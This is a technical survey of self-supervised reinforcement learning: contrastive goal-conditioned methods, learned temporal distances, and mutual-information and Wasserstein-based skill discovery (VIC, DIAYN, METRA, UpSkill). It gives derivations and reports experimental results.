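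The classifier learns the return directly from examples, so this method, unlike DISCERN, never computes a reward. The policy learns to choose actions that the classifier scores highly.

The agent's experience comes from episodes with many different goals, so the classifier learns how likely an action is to lead to g under a mixture of goals, not when the agent is trying to reach g. An action can look poor for reaching a goal because the agent was usually pursuing a different goal when it took that action. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still improves, up to a bounded error, if the classifier is perfect and the environment has finitely many states and actions. The proof requires a filter that discards stretches of experience that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. The filter could hurt performance in their tests,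 so they left it out of their main experiments, which the guarantee therefore doesn't cover.

### From C-learning to contrastive reinforcement learning

*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) introduced the idea of using this classifier to reach goals. The paper starts from a puzzle about continuous spaces, where any randomness in movement makes the chance of hitting an exact position zero. An agent rewarded only for an exact match should therefore learn that every action is worth nothing. Hindsight relabelling produces values above zero, but it wasn't clear what they measured. They can't be probability densities, because they never exceed 1 and densities can. For example, a uniform density on the interval from 0 to ½ is 2.

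C-learning estimates the density through the classifier. The simplest version needs trajectories from the policy in question, so it can't use old data to judge a new policy. The full version avoids this with a recursive relationship:

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(next state is g) + γ × average of p(g | s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. The classifier trains on the next state as a true example with weight 1 − γ. It trains on each random state both as a false example and as a true example, with the true example weighted by γ times the classifier's odds for that state at s′ and a′. This is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate using a later estimate.

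On a continuous version of a gridworld, Q-learning with relabelling had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning when both used data from the policy they were predicting. With data from a different policy, C-learning's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's. On simulated robots, C-learning did about as well as the best relabelling methods on the simpler tasks and substantially better at manipulating objects with a robot arm. According to the theory, relabelling should use random states as goals a fraction (1 + γ)/2 of the time. People had been tuning this fraction by hand, and the predicted value was almost exactly the best one in experiments.

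Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, is simpler because it drops the recursion and takes its true examples from recorded trajectories. It scores a candidate state by the dot product of two embeddings, φ(s, a) for the state and action and ψ(g) for the candidate. False examples therefore take very little extra computation. In a batch of 256 trajectories, every true future state can serve as a false one for the other 255 state–action pairs, which gives 65,280 false examples.

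The researchers compared contrastive learning with three other methods that need no outside reward: relabelling with a standard learning algorithm, imitation of relabelled trajectories, and a model that predicts the density of future states. When the agents were given exact positions, only contrastive learning solved the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. With images, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on one of the pushing tasks, but the other methods made no progress. The density model performed best on a maze where the goal was only a pair of coordinates. In a follow-up test on a pushing task, contrastive learning outperformed the density model when the goal had four or more dimensions.

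With an added term that rewards imitating the data, the method also worked on fixed datasets, where the agent can't try new actions. In the two largest mazes, it reached 48.6% and 54.1% of goals, compared with 39.6% and 47.5% for IQL, a strong method based on temporal differences. But IQL didn't relabel goals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the contrastive loss.

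### Choosing among many candidates

Later work mostly replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a multiple-choice one. The classifier sees one true future state g₁ among N candidates, much as DISCERN's discriminator sees the goal among decoys, and minimises the InfoNCE loss:

−log [exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)]

Adding the same number to all candidates' scores for one state and action doesn't change this loss, because the number cancels. In the example above, subtracting 2 from all the first action's scores would lower its score for the goal from 3.0 to 1.0, below the second action's 1.6. The agent would then choose the wrong action, even though the classifier would be as good as before.

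Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the square of log Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ), which keeps the offset roughly the same for every action. With this penalty, InfoNCE did better than the yes-or-no loss on three tasks. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) reverse the choice, so the classifier picks the state and action that led to a given future state. Any offset then depends only on the future state, so it can't change the ranking of actions.

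### Exploration with a single hard goal

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied a range of goals for the agent to practise on. *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) kept only the hardest. The agent received one observation of the finished task, such as a peg in a hole, and tried to reach it in every episode. It still trained its policy on many goals taken from its own experience. The researchers expected the method to fail, because the classifier cannot tell what leads to the goal until the agent has reached it once.

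The tasks were moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg and getting through a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of the three robot tasks in 600,000 episodes each, or the maze in 400,000. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of 9,329 episodes with the bins, 3,197 with the box, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. They later did much better than agents trained on a human-designed range of easy and hard goals. The other methods, including one with a detailed hand-written reward, rarely reached the goal, though one that proposes its own intermediate goals made some progress in the maze.

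The robots learned skills in a sensible order, first moving the hand, then pushing the object, then picking it up. The solutions also differed between training runs. One agent flicked the block over the wall between the bins, and another lifted it across.

Two ablations narrow down the cause of the gain. Training the policy only on the hard goal made it perform worse, so the gain doesn't come from specialising in that goal. Replacing the two embeddings with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together removed the advantage across the range of goals.

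An explanation from Bastankhah and colleagues assumes that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average embedding ψ of the states that follow. The score for the goal is then the average of ψ(future state)·ψ(g), so the agent in effect collects a reward for visiting states whose embeddings resemble the goal's. At the start of training, nearly all embeddings are alike, so nearly every state resembles the goal. As the agent explores a region without finding the goal, training lowers the resemblance there, and the agent moves on to states that still resemble the goal. After the agent reaches the goal, the states along its path come to resemble the goal, so it keeps returning.

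The proof that resemblance to the goal falls in explored regions assumes that the goal's embedding is fixed, which is most realistic when the goal is far away. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified version with no neural network, tested on a four-room maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The pattern seems to arise because the embeddings have too few dimensions to keep a component that doesn't help tell states apart. It also means that during the search, the score is a learned similarity, like DISCERN's reward, rather than a probability of reaching the goal. Unlike DISCERN's reward, the score falls wherever the agent has searched without finding the goal.

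### Much deeper networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues, whose humanoids learned to vault walls, tested how much contrastive reinforcement learning could benefit from more layers. In ten simulated tasks, they counted how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Six of the tasks show the range of results.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
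|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a certain depth, at 8 layers in the four-legged robot's big maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped one. The 64-layer agents beat every other method on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, the humanoid mazes, the deep agents only caught up with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm rewarded for being near the goal, which learned faster. Extra depth barely helped soft actor-critic or relabelling, so the contrastive loss seems to matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that classification losses may scale better, as they have in language models.

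Pictures of the learned scores show that extra layers can help the network account for walls. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, a 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in the way. A 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor. According to the derivation, the best classifier accounts for walls, but a small network can still score places by their resemblance to the goal.

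Deeper networks also gather better data. To separate this from the effect of depth on learning, the researchers had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. This may help to explain why depth mostly failed to help on fixed datasets, where performance fell sharply in two of three environments. Deeper networks also take longer to train. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 with 64 and 134 with 1,024.

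Three papers from 2026 change other parts of the method. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, by Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, feeds the contrastive scores into PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from fresh experience and so needs no store of old trajectories. It partly targets discrete actions, which earlier work had mostly neglected. *Three Steps at a Time* gives the classifier a short sequence of actions instead of one. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* keeps the value function derived above, the probability of being at the goal after a random delay, and uses the embeddings for planning.

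### Learning a distance instead

A classifier can also learn how close two states are in time without learning about actions. *Walk the Random Walk* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2022) trains a reachability network to predict whether a random walk visited two states within a set number of steps of each other. The network's output then serves as a reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

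This worked for pushing a puck, where replacing the learned reward with the puck's true distance from its target made little difference. The agent also learned to put its hand where the goal showed it, 0.02 units away on average, compared with 0.08 for an agent rewarded only for the puck's position. With images, the puck finished 0.041 from its target, closer than with Skew-Fit, an earlier method (0.049), but much farther than with LEXA (0.023), which learns a model of the environment.

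In a four-room maze, the reachability reward led the agent into the wall between the first room and the last. The network is trained only to recognise whether states are close, so its output is unreliable for distant ones. To fix this, the researchers linked stored states that the network classified as close and counted the links on the shortest path. The agent then reached nearly every goal.

Contrastive reinforcement learning doesn't need this step because its true examples can come from any number of steps ahead. Its examples also record which state came first. The reachability network's labels are the same in either order, so they can't capture the fact that jumping off a ledge is easier than getting back up.

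*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns a distance in time steps from a different principle. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. If the target distribution is a single goal state and movement costs one unit per time step, this is the average number of steps from the states the agent visits to the goal. Computing it directly is hard, but an equivalent "dual" problem needs only a function f(s, g) that changes by at most 1 per time step. Training makes f as high as possible at the goal compared with the agent's own states, and the gap is the distance. The reward for arriving in s′ is

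r = f(s′, g) − f(g, g)

If s′ is four steps from the goal, the ideal reward is −4. An agent that maximises this reward reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average. Maximising a discounted probability of arrival does not always do this. Suppose one route takes 5 steps half the time and 95 the other half, while another always takes 40. The second is faster on average, at 40 steps versus 50. But with γ = 0.9, and an agent that stays at the goal once it arrives, the first has a value of about 0.33 and the second 0.016. A small γ can therefore make the agent prefer a route with some chance of arriving early over one that is faster on average.

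### Goals the agent cannot reach exactly

DISCERN gives a middling reward to a final state that matches half the goal. A reward based on the probability of arrival gives no such partial credit in principle, which seems like a serious problem for a robot that will never stop at exactly the right point.

Training needs no tolerance ε or rule for measuring distance, because the score depends on the ratio of an action's chance of reaching the goal to the average chance. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of leading to within a centimetre of the goal, and the average chance is 0.1%. The ratio is 20. If halving the margin halves both chances, to 1% and 0.05%, the ratio is still 20. Both chances shrink to zero as the margin does, but the score, which is the natural log of the ratio, stays at about 3.0. People still need a tolerance to count successes, such as the 5 centimetres used in the robot pushing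 tasks.

The ratio also reduces the influence of features the agent can't control, such as the fish in Seaquest. If the fish's later positions don't depend on what the agent sees or does now, a rare arrangement of fish lowers the goal image's probability by the same factor after every action and in experience as a whole, so the factor cancels. The cancellation is less exact for slow fish, because after a short delay they are still near where they started.

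A trained network may still depend on such details. In an image-based pushing task, Eysenbach and colleagues found that success fell only from 78% to 73% when they changed the object's colour, but fell to zero when they changed the table from white to yellow. They suspect the table had a larger effect because it fills so much of the image.

A goal the agent has never come near, and perhaps never could, is harder to handle. It never appears as a true example or a random one, so both probabilities in the ratio are zero and the ratio is undefined. The network still outputs a score by extrapolating from the states it was trained on. Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze. The agent appeared to head towards it and then got stuck, leaving a fair number of places unexplored.

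## Recognising which skill the agent was following

Goal-reaching methods need goals, and they struggle with goals the agent has never come near. Skill discovery gives the agent a code z instead of a goal, and rewards the agent when a discriminator q(z | s) can infer z from the states the agent visits.

### Variational Intrinsic Control

Gregor and colleagues wanted to find everything an agent can reliably do from a given state, whether or not it helps with any task. In their method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the agent draws an option at the start of an episode and follows it until choosing a special action to end it. The discriminator, an inference network, then uses the first and last states to estimate which option the agent was following, and the agent receives the reward log q − log p. The agent becomes more likely to draw options that earn high rewards.

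The simplest test is a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. After each step, the environment has a 20% chance of pushing the agent in a random direction. The agent has 30 equally likely options, each with a 5% chance of ending at every step. The reward is ln 30 + ln q, which is at most 3.4 nats. After training, each option led to its own small patch of the grid. The random pushes make it more rewarding for the options to spread out, because two options that aim for neighbouring cells often end in the same one.

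This version worked with a linear model and a small number of options, but failed with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the reward was noisy and kept changing as the inference network learned, so the policy had no stable target. Training succeeded when they alternated between holding the reward fixed while the policy trained and holding the policy fixed while the inference network trained. Even then, only some runs worked with a continuous range of options.

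When the agent first reaches a state, the inference network has not learned which option leads there and will probably predict the wrong one. The resulting low reward makes the agent less likely to return, even though the state could have become the destination of a new option.

A second version of VIC does not use codes. The inference network is given the final observation and infers each action the agent took to reach it, so it has a meaningful target from the start of training. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, the agent learned to go straight through narrow doorways that a random walk rarely crosses. Its average mutual information was 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 400 end points that an observer could tell apart perfectly. Adding two distracting objects that moved at random did not lower the mutual information.

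### DIAYN's objective

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended skill discovery to simulated robots with neural networks. Their method, DIAYN, maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

where S is a visited state, A an action and Z the skill's code. The first term is high when the skill determines which states the agent visits. The second is high when the skills, taken together, act in varied ways. The third penalises skills that differ only in their actions, since an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. If a robot grips a cup harder and the cup doesn't move, for instance, the two grips look the same.

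Writing out the two mutual information terms gives

[H(Z) − H(Z | S)] + H(A | S) − [H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)]

and H(A | S) cancels, which leaves

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is largest when every code is equally likely, so DIAYN fixes a uniform distribution over codes. The term −H(Z | S) favours states that reveal the code. The last term favours skills that act as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly close to another skill's states will keep entering them, which makes the two skills harder for the discriminator to tell apart, so they score higher when they are further apart.

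The first two terms give the same reward formula as in VIC:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

The agent receives this reward at every step, whereas VIC gives one reward at the end. The agent draws a code at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm, adds the entropy term separately, as a bonus for random actions with a weight of 0.1. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small weight produced skills that went far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger weight made the skills visit more varied states, but a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

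### The reward with eight skills

With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8 and −ln p(z) is ln 8, or about 2.08. The reward then depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill.

| Probability of the right skill | ln q | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.53 |
| 0.125 (chance) | −2.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.08 |

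Raising the discriminator's probability for the correct skill from chance to 50% adds 1.39 nats, which is most of the available reward. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.11 nats, so the agent has little reason to change a skill that the discriminator already recognises.

The constant 2.08 matters when an episode can end early, even though the policy can't affect it. Suppose a robot can stay upright for 100 steps while the discriminator is 90% sure of its skill, or fall over after one step with the discriminator at chance. Without the constant, staying upright earns a total of −10.5 and falling earns −2.08, so the robot should fall over at once. With the constant, staying upright earns 197 and falling earns 0. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore keep it, but suggest removing it in tasks where the agent should finish quickly, such as mountain car, where a car has to rock back and forth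 to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit-fly behaviour, still uses the formula. Its 50 equally likely skills raise the maximum reward to ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

### The best skills on a grid

On a simple grid, the best skills divide the cells evenly between them. With two skills on an eight-by-eight grid, for example, one could wander only in the top half and the other only in the bottom half. Every cell would then identify the skill, so H(Z | S) would be 0 and the mutual information would be ln 2, its maximum. With eight skills, each would have eight of the 64 cells and earn the full ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, at every step. This assumes episodes are long enough that the starting cell doesn't matter.

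Mutual information alone does not require the even division, although Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as the unique optimum. Mutual information is also ln 2 if one skill keeps to the top row and the other to the remaining seven, or if each skill stays in its own corner by pushing against the wall.

The entropy term favours an even division because it allows more random movement. A skill can move freely inside its own region, but in a cell on the border, one of its four moves would take it into the other skill's region. When each skill has four rows, a quarter of its cells are on the border. When one skill has a single row and the other has seven, the shares of border cells are 100% and 14%, an average of 57%. For the same reason, DIAYN favours regions with short borders, and borders at bottlenecks such as doorways.

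This preference is weak at the weight used in the experiments. With four possible moves, the entropy is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the weight is 0.1. A skill that always repeats one action therefore loses at most 0.14 nats per step, compared with the 2.08 it can gain by being recognisable among eight skills.

### Half cheetah, hopper and ant

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three standard simulated robots. The half cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant, which has four legs and a state of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

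The researchers also scored each skill on the robots' usual task, which is to move forward fast. Several hopper skills scored at least 1,000, the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 range that standard algorithms reach when trained on the task reward. Many half-cheetah skills also scored well. No ant skill beat 1,000. An untrained ant scores about that much because the task rewards staying alive and penalises using the motors.

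*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) reports a partly successful replication of DIAYN, using the original settings and 50 skills. The replication matched the original results on hopper, mountain car and a pole-balancing task, but not on half cheetah or ant. The half cheetah stayed in fixed poses for entire episodes, sometimes lying on its back. The discriminator's error was low, so training had gone well by DIAYN's measure.

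Their explanation is based on when episodes end. A hopper's episode stops when it falls, and fallen hoppers look much alike, so the skills have to balance to remain recognisable. A half cheetah's episode continues after a fall, and its 17-number state allows many distinct motionless poses. The hopper's impressive skills therefore depend partly on a rule that people wrote into the simulator. The two papers' findings on half cheetah still conflict, since Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills.

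DIAYN's skills can overlap for part of an episode. In one test, the agent started in a corridor that opened into a large room. All the skills went down the corridor, where the discriminator couldn't tell them apart, and then spread out in the room. The higher rewards in the room made up for the low ones in the corridor.

### Fixed and learned distributions over skills

VIC can learn how often to use each option, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that this leads the agent to practise the skills that are already easiest to recognise more and more often. They derive the best distribution for a given discriminator, in which p(z) is proportional to the exponential of the average ln q for that skill. Suppose the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 when the agent follows one of eight skills, and 0.3 when it follows any of the other seven. The best distribution then uses the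 first skill 30% of the time and each of the others 10%. Because the first skill gets three times as much practice as any other, its advantage is likely to grow at the next update.

The researchers measured the loss of variety by the effective number of skills, e to the power H(Z), which is 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. Learning the distribution reduced this number about tenfold. They added the learned distribution to DIAYN, so the experiment didn't test VIC's complete algorithm. VIC's own 30-option grid experiment had used a fixed uniform distribution.

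Božić and colleagues argue that fixing the distribution has a drawback. H(Z) is at its maximum from the start, so the agent gets full credit for having 50 skills even when it is stuck on its back. If it had to choose new options from there, they would all look alike and earn little, so the reward would reflect how helpless the agent was. This diagnosis is plausible, but their experiments covered only DIAYN and did not test whether VIC's approach would have got the half cheetah moving. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) brings back a learned distribution, with goal states in place of codes. The agent earns more when the range of goals contains more states it can reach, which gives it an incentive to widen the distribution.

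### Putting the skills to use

Eysenbach and colleagues tried three uses for the learned skills. The simplest was fine-tuning, in which they tested every skill on the task, picked the one with the highest task reward and continued training it on that reward. On all three robots, this was faster than starting from random weights. The comparison doesn't count the steps spent on learning the skills, because they assume the agent can practise without a task reward as much as it needs to.

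In hierarchical control, a second policy learns which skill to use next. On the half cheetah, it chose a skill every 10 steps to jump over hurdles 25 centimetres high and three metres apart. On the ant, it chose a skill every 100 steps to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward of 1 for each. DIAYN did better on both tasks than three methods without a hierarchy, including one that rewards exploration. Restricting the discriminator's input to the ant's centre of mass improved the waypoint results further, but this required prior knowledge of what kind of skill would be useful.

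The third use is imitation. Given a recording of an expert's states, without its actions, the agent picks the skill that maximises the product

q(z | s₁) × q(z | s₂) × … × q(z | s_N)

A skill has to fit the whole recording to score well. If the discriminator gives one skill a probability of 0.6 in each of three states, the product is 0.22. A skill with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 gets only 0.04. With this method, the half cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand.

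In 600 further tests on simpler control tasks, DIAYN's imitations were closer to the expert than those of versions with less random actions, a learned distribution over skills, or only five skills. A high discriminator score also predicted a close match, so a user could tell in advance when an imitation was likely to fail. The experts in these tests were skills from another DIAYN training run, which makes a close match more likely than with a human expert. The agent can only choose among behaviours it has already found, as the failed handstand showed.

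### Several discriminators on one robot

DIAYN's discriminator can identify a skill from one reliable clue, and the agent can provide plenty of clues by holding different poses without moving. Cui and colleagues therefore divided their quadruped's 33 sensor readings among three discriminators. One receives linear and angular velocity, another the direction of gravity, and the third the positions and speeds of the joints. The reward is the average of the three discriminators' log-probabilities for the right skill, minus ln p(z).

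With 100 skills, the maximum is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. A robot that stands still in a pose that only the joint sensors can identify gets a third of this, 1.54 nats, if the other two discriminators are at chance. If its tilt also identifies the skill, it gets two-thirds. To get the rest, it has to move in a way that identifies the skill. The average is still a lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and all the sensors, because no group of sensors can carry more information than the whole set. A single discriminator that saw all the sensors could give a tighter bound, but the robot can only make the average large by making its skill identifiable from every group.

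The researchers trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 10,000 iterations, then ran each skill for 20 seconds and divided the range of each velocity and tilt reading into 50 bins. By this measure, the three discriminators did better than any single one. Reward rose fastest with the single discriminator that saw all the sensors, but the resulting skills were mostly motionless, so a rising reward is not good evidence that skills are becoming more varied. The trained policy also ran on a real Unitree A1 robot.

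*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) also splits up a four-legged robot's state, but gives each part its own code as well as its own reward. One code might control the robot's position and another its turning, so an operator can combine them. In the navigation test, a higher-level policy had to use the skills to reach points up to 15 metres away on rough ground.

| Skills | Share of goals reached |
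|---|---|
| DIAYN, one code for position and turning | 3.4% |
| DIAYN, separate codes | 3.9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 79.7% |
| Hand-designed walking controller | 87.1% |

Separate codes more than tripled the variety of positions that DIAYN's skills reached, but hardly helped with navigation. The large gain in navigation came from using METRA, a method that rewards skills for travelling far, to control position. Dividing up the sensors can stop a robot from relying on a single clue, but doesn't reward it for travelling. All the versions in the table also included hand-written rewards for safe, stable movement.

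Cathomen and colleagues found that robots trained with one code for a whole episode tended to ignore later changes of code, perhaps because the policy had learned to infer its skill from the robot's current pose and continue with that skill. Changing the code several times per episode during training fixed this.

### UpSkill: codes for language-model answers

A language model that answers the same question five times often gives five similar answers, which wastes attempts when only one has to be right. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies skill discovery to this problem. It puts a label such as "Strategy 3" before the question, where the number z ranges from 1 to 5, and rewards the model for answers that depend on z.

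UpSkill doesn't need a separate discriminator, because a language model can calculate the probability of its own answer under each code. For every token (a word or part of a word), the reward adds

ln [probability of the token under code z / average probability under all five codes]

A token that only one code would produce adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and a token that is equally likely under every code adds nothing. The full reward also includes a point for a correct answer and can include a penalty for drifting from the original model.

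The sum can be much larger than the mutual information between code and answer, which Shah and colleagues say it estimates. With five codes, the mutual information can't exceed 1.61 nats, but the sum averaged about 8 in some training runs. This happens because the formula weights all five codes equally at every token, even when the start of the answer has already revealed the code. The model therefore keeps earning reward for making the rest of the answer distinctive.

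A small arithmetic task shows the intended effect. A tiny model receives three digits and must combine two of them to make the third. When trained on correctness alone, the model gave the same answer under every code, so its success rate was 79.3% with either one attempt or five. With the additional reward, different codes specialised in different operations. The chance that at least one of five attempts was right rose to 89.7%, but the success rate of a single attempt fell to 39.0%. With a stronger starting model and a penalty for drifting from it, the additional reward slightly lowered the five-attempt score.

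The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. In each cell below, the first number is the average accuracy of a single answer, and the second is the share of problems where at least one of five answers was correct.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 53.4% / 86.0% | 58.5% / 89.8% | 64.7% / 93.0% |
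| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77.0% / 90.4% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 78.0% / 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 31.2% / 70.4% | 36.2% / 75.6% | 20.4% / 60.6% |

Qwen improved on both measures. With five attempts per problem, Llama solved four more problems out of 500 than it did with ordinary training, but its single-answer accuracy was six points lower. The small R1 model got worse and often repeated a word or phrase endlessly. These results are from the best runs for each method and exclude runs that collapsed. A common cause of collapse was the model learning to produce a different kind of gibberish for each code, which earns a high code reward.

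Most strikingly, training Qwen with the code reward alone, without telling it which answers were correct, raised its five-attempt score from 86.0% to 91.2%, though the researchers had to use a version saved before training collapsed. The benefits did not extend to programming problems, and using 10 or 20 codes did not improve the five-attempt score.

Shah and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the five-attempt score improves with mutual information. One assumption is that the more a code changes the model's answers, the more it changes the chance of being right. The codes that Qwen learned give reason to doubt this. In one version, some codes made Qwen answer in Spanish, in Chinese or in the style of a program, and switching to Spanish changes nearly every token without necessarily changing the method of solution.

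### A code and a goal

The codes in all these methods are interchangeable. If an agent has eight skills, there are 40,320 ways to assign the numbers 1 to 8 to them, and the agent earns the same reward under each as long as the discriminator learns the same assignment. A goal state, by contrast, specifies the outcome the agent should reach. For example, an image of a submarine near the surface shows where the submarine should be, so a person can check whether the agent put it there.

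Goals and skills are closely related mathematically. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) treats both as variables that determine which reward the agent maximises, and notes that such a variable can be just an index, as in DIAYN. Choi and colleagues also place goal-reaching and skill discovery in a single family of methods. The difference matters more to people who want to use the trained agent. They can give a goal-conditioned policy a picture of what they want, but with DIAYN they first have to find out what each code does, either by trying all the skills or by running the discriminator on a demonstration.

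A code may not even keep the same meaning within one agent. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for codes that represent ways of solving problems. Changing the code should change the method used on a given problem, and the same code should stand for the same method on related problems. A code can meet the first requirement but fail the second if, for example, it stands for induction in one proof and proof by contradiction in the next. Mutual information measured separately for each problem, as in UpSkill's objective, would not reveal this inconsistency.

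Codes can represent behaviours that a single goal state can't, such as a backflip or a steady run, which are sequences of states. DIAYN can assign a code to either, because it rewards the agent throughout the episode and doesn't require the behaviour to end in a particular state.

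## Skills that can be told apart and skills that lie far apart

In Božić and colleagues' replication, some half cheetahs held fixed poses. DIAYN gave them little incentive to move, because a pose that identifies the skill receives as much reward as a run to the far end of a track.

### A reward that stops growing

DIAYN's reward barely grows once the discriminator is nearly certain. Raising the probability of the right skill from 0.99 to 0.999 adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009 nats, however many skills there are. Raising it from 0.999 to 1 adds another 0.001.

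Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and has two equally likely skills. One takes a single step to the left and stays there, and the other does the same to the right. The agent's position then identifies its skill with certainty, so it earns ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every time step, which is the most that two skills can earn. If the skills instead walk 100 steps in opposite directions, they still earn 0.69 nats per time step. DIAYN's small bonus for random actions favors staying a few steps clear of the middle, where one skill could be mistaken for the other, but it doesn't favor going further.

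Distance between skills increases mutual information when it keeps them from being confused with each other, as it did for VIC's options on the grid with random pushes. Once the skills are far enough apart to avoid mix-ups, more distance does not increase mutual information.

One remedy is to keep mutual information but also encourage exploration. *COLLIE* (2026) lists some methods that gather varied experience with a separate exploration technique and others that add an entropy bonus to the reward. Another is to replace mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account.

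### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of state-code pairs. The real pairs match each state with the code the agent was following when it got there, and the shuffled pairs match each state with a code drawn at random. The divergence depends on the probability of each pair but not on the distance between states, so multiplying every position in the corridor by 100 would leave the mutual information unchanged.

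Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, keep the comparison but replace the divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average movement needed to turn one collection into the other. This gives the Wasserstein dependency measure:

I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z))

In the corridor, the left-going skill has the code −1 and the right-going skill has the code +1. The real pairs are (left, −1) and (right, +1), each half the time. In the shuffled pairs, all four combinations are equally common, so half of them have the wrong code for their position. With the codes fixed, correcting a mismatched pair means moving its position to the other side. If the skills stop one step from the start, half of the pairs move 2 steps, an average of 1 step over all pairs. If they stop 100 steps from the start, half of the pairs move 200 steps, an average of 100. The mutual information is ln 2 in both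 cases.

### From the measure to METRA's reward

Like *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, METRA uses the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. This requires a function f(s, z) that scores real pairs as far above shuffled ones as possible while changing by at most 1 per unit of distance. The agent could use this score as a reward, but it would have to compare its own code with many random ones at every step. Park and colleagues remove the need for these comparisons in three steps.

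The first step is to write the score as a dot product, f(s, z) = φ(s)·ψ(z), where φ turns a state into a short list of numbers and ψ does the same for a code. This loses no generality if the lists can be long enough.

They then apply the measure only to the last state of the episode, s_T, as VIC does. The change in φ over an episode is the sum of its changes at each step:

φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) = [φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + …

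The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the code, so subtracting φ(s₀) leaves the measure unchanged. The agent can therefore receive its reward in parts over time.

Finally, they set ψ(z) = z and choose codes that average to zero. The average score of the shuffled pairs is then zero, so there is no need for random codes. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The remaining choice is the distance. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. This makes the condition on φ simple: for any two states one step apart,

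‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

φ can then change by at most k over k steps, so the distance between two states in φ never exceeds their temporal distance. The condition also makes sense for camera images, because the number of steps between two states doesn't depend on how many pixels differ.

In the corridor, the best φ is the agent's position. With code +1, a step to the right earns 1, a step to the left earns −1 and standing still earns 0. An agent that walks 100 steps to the right earns 100, while one that takes a single step to the right and stops earns 1. An agent that takes 60 steps to the right and 40 to the left earns only 20, because the total depends on how far to the right of its starting point it ends up.

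If φ has two dimensions, the code can be a vector of length 1 pointing in any direction. The reward for a step of length 1 in φ is 1 if the step points the same way as the code, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees off, and 0 if it is at a right angle.

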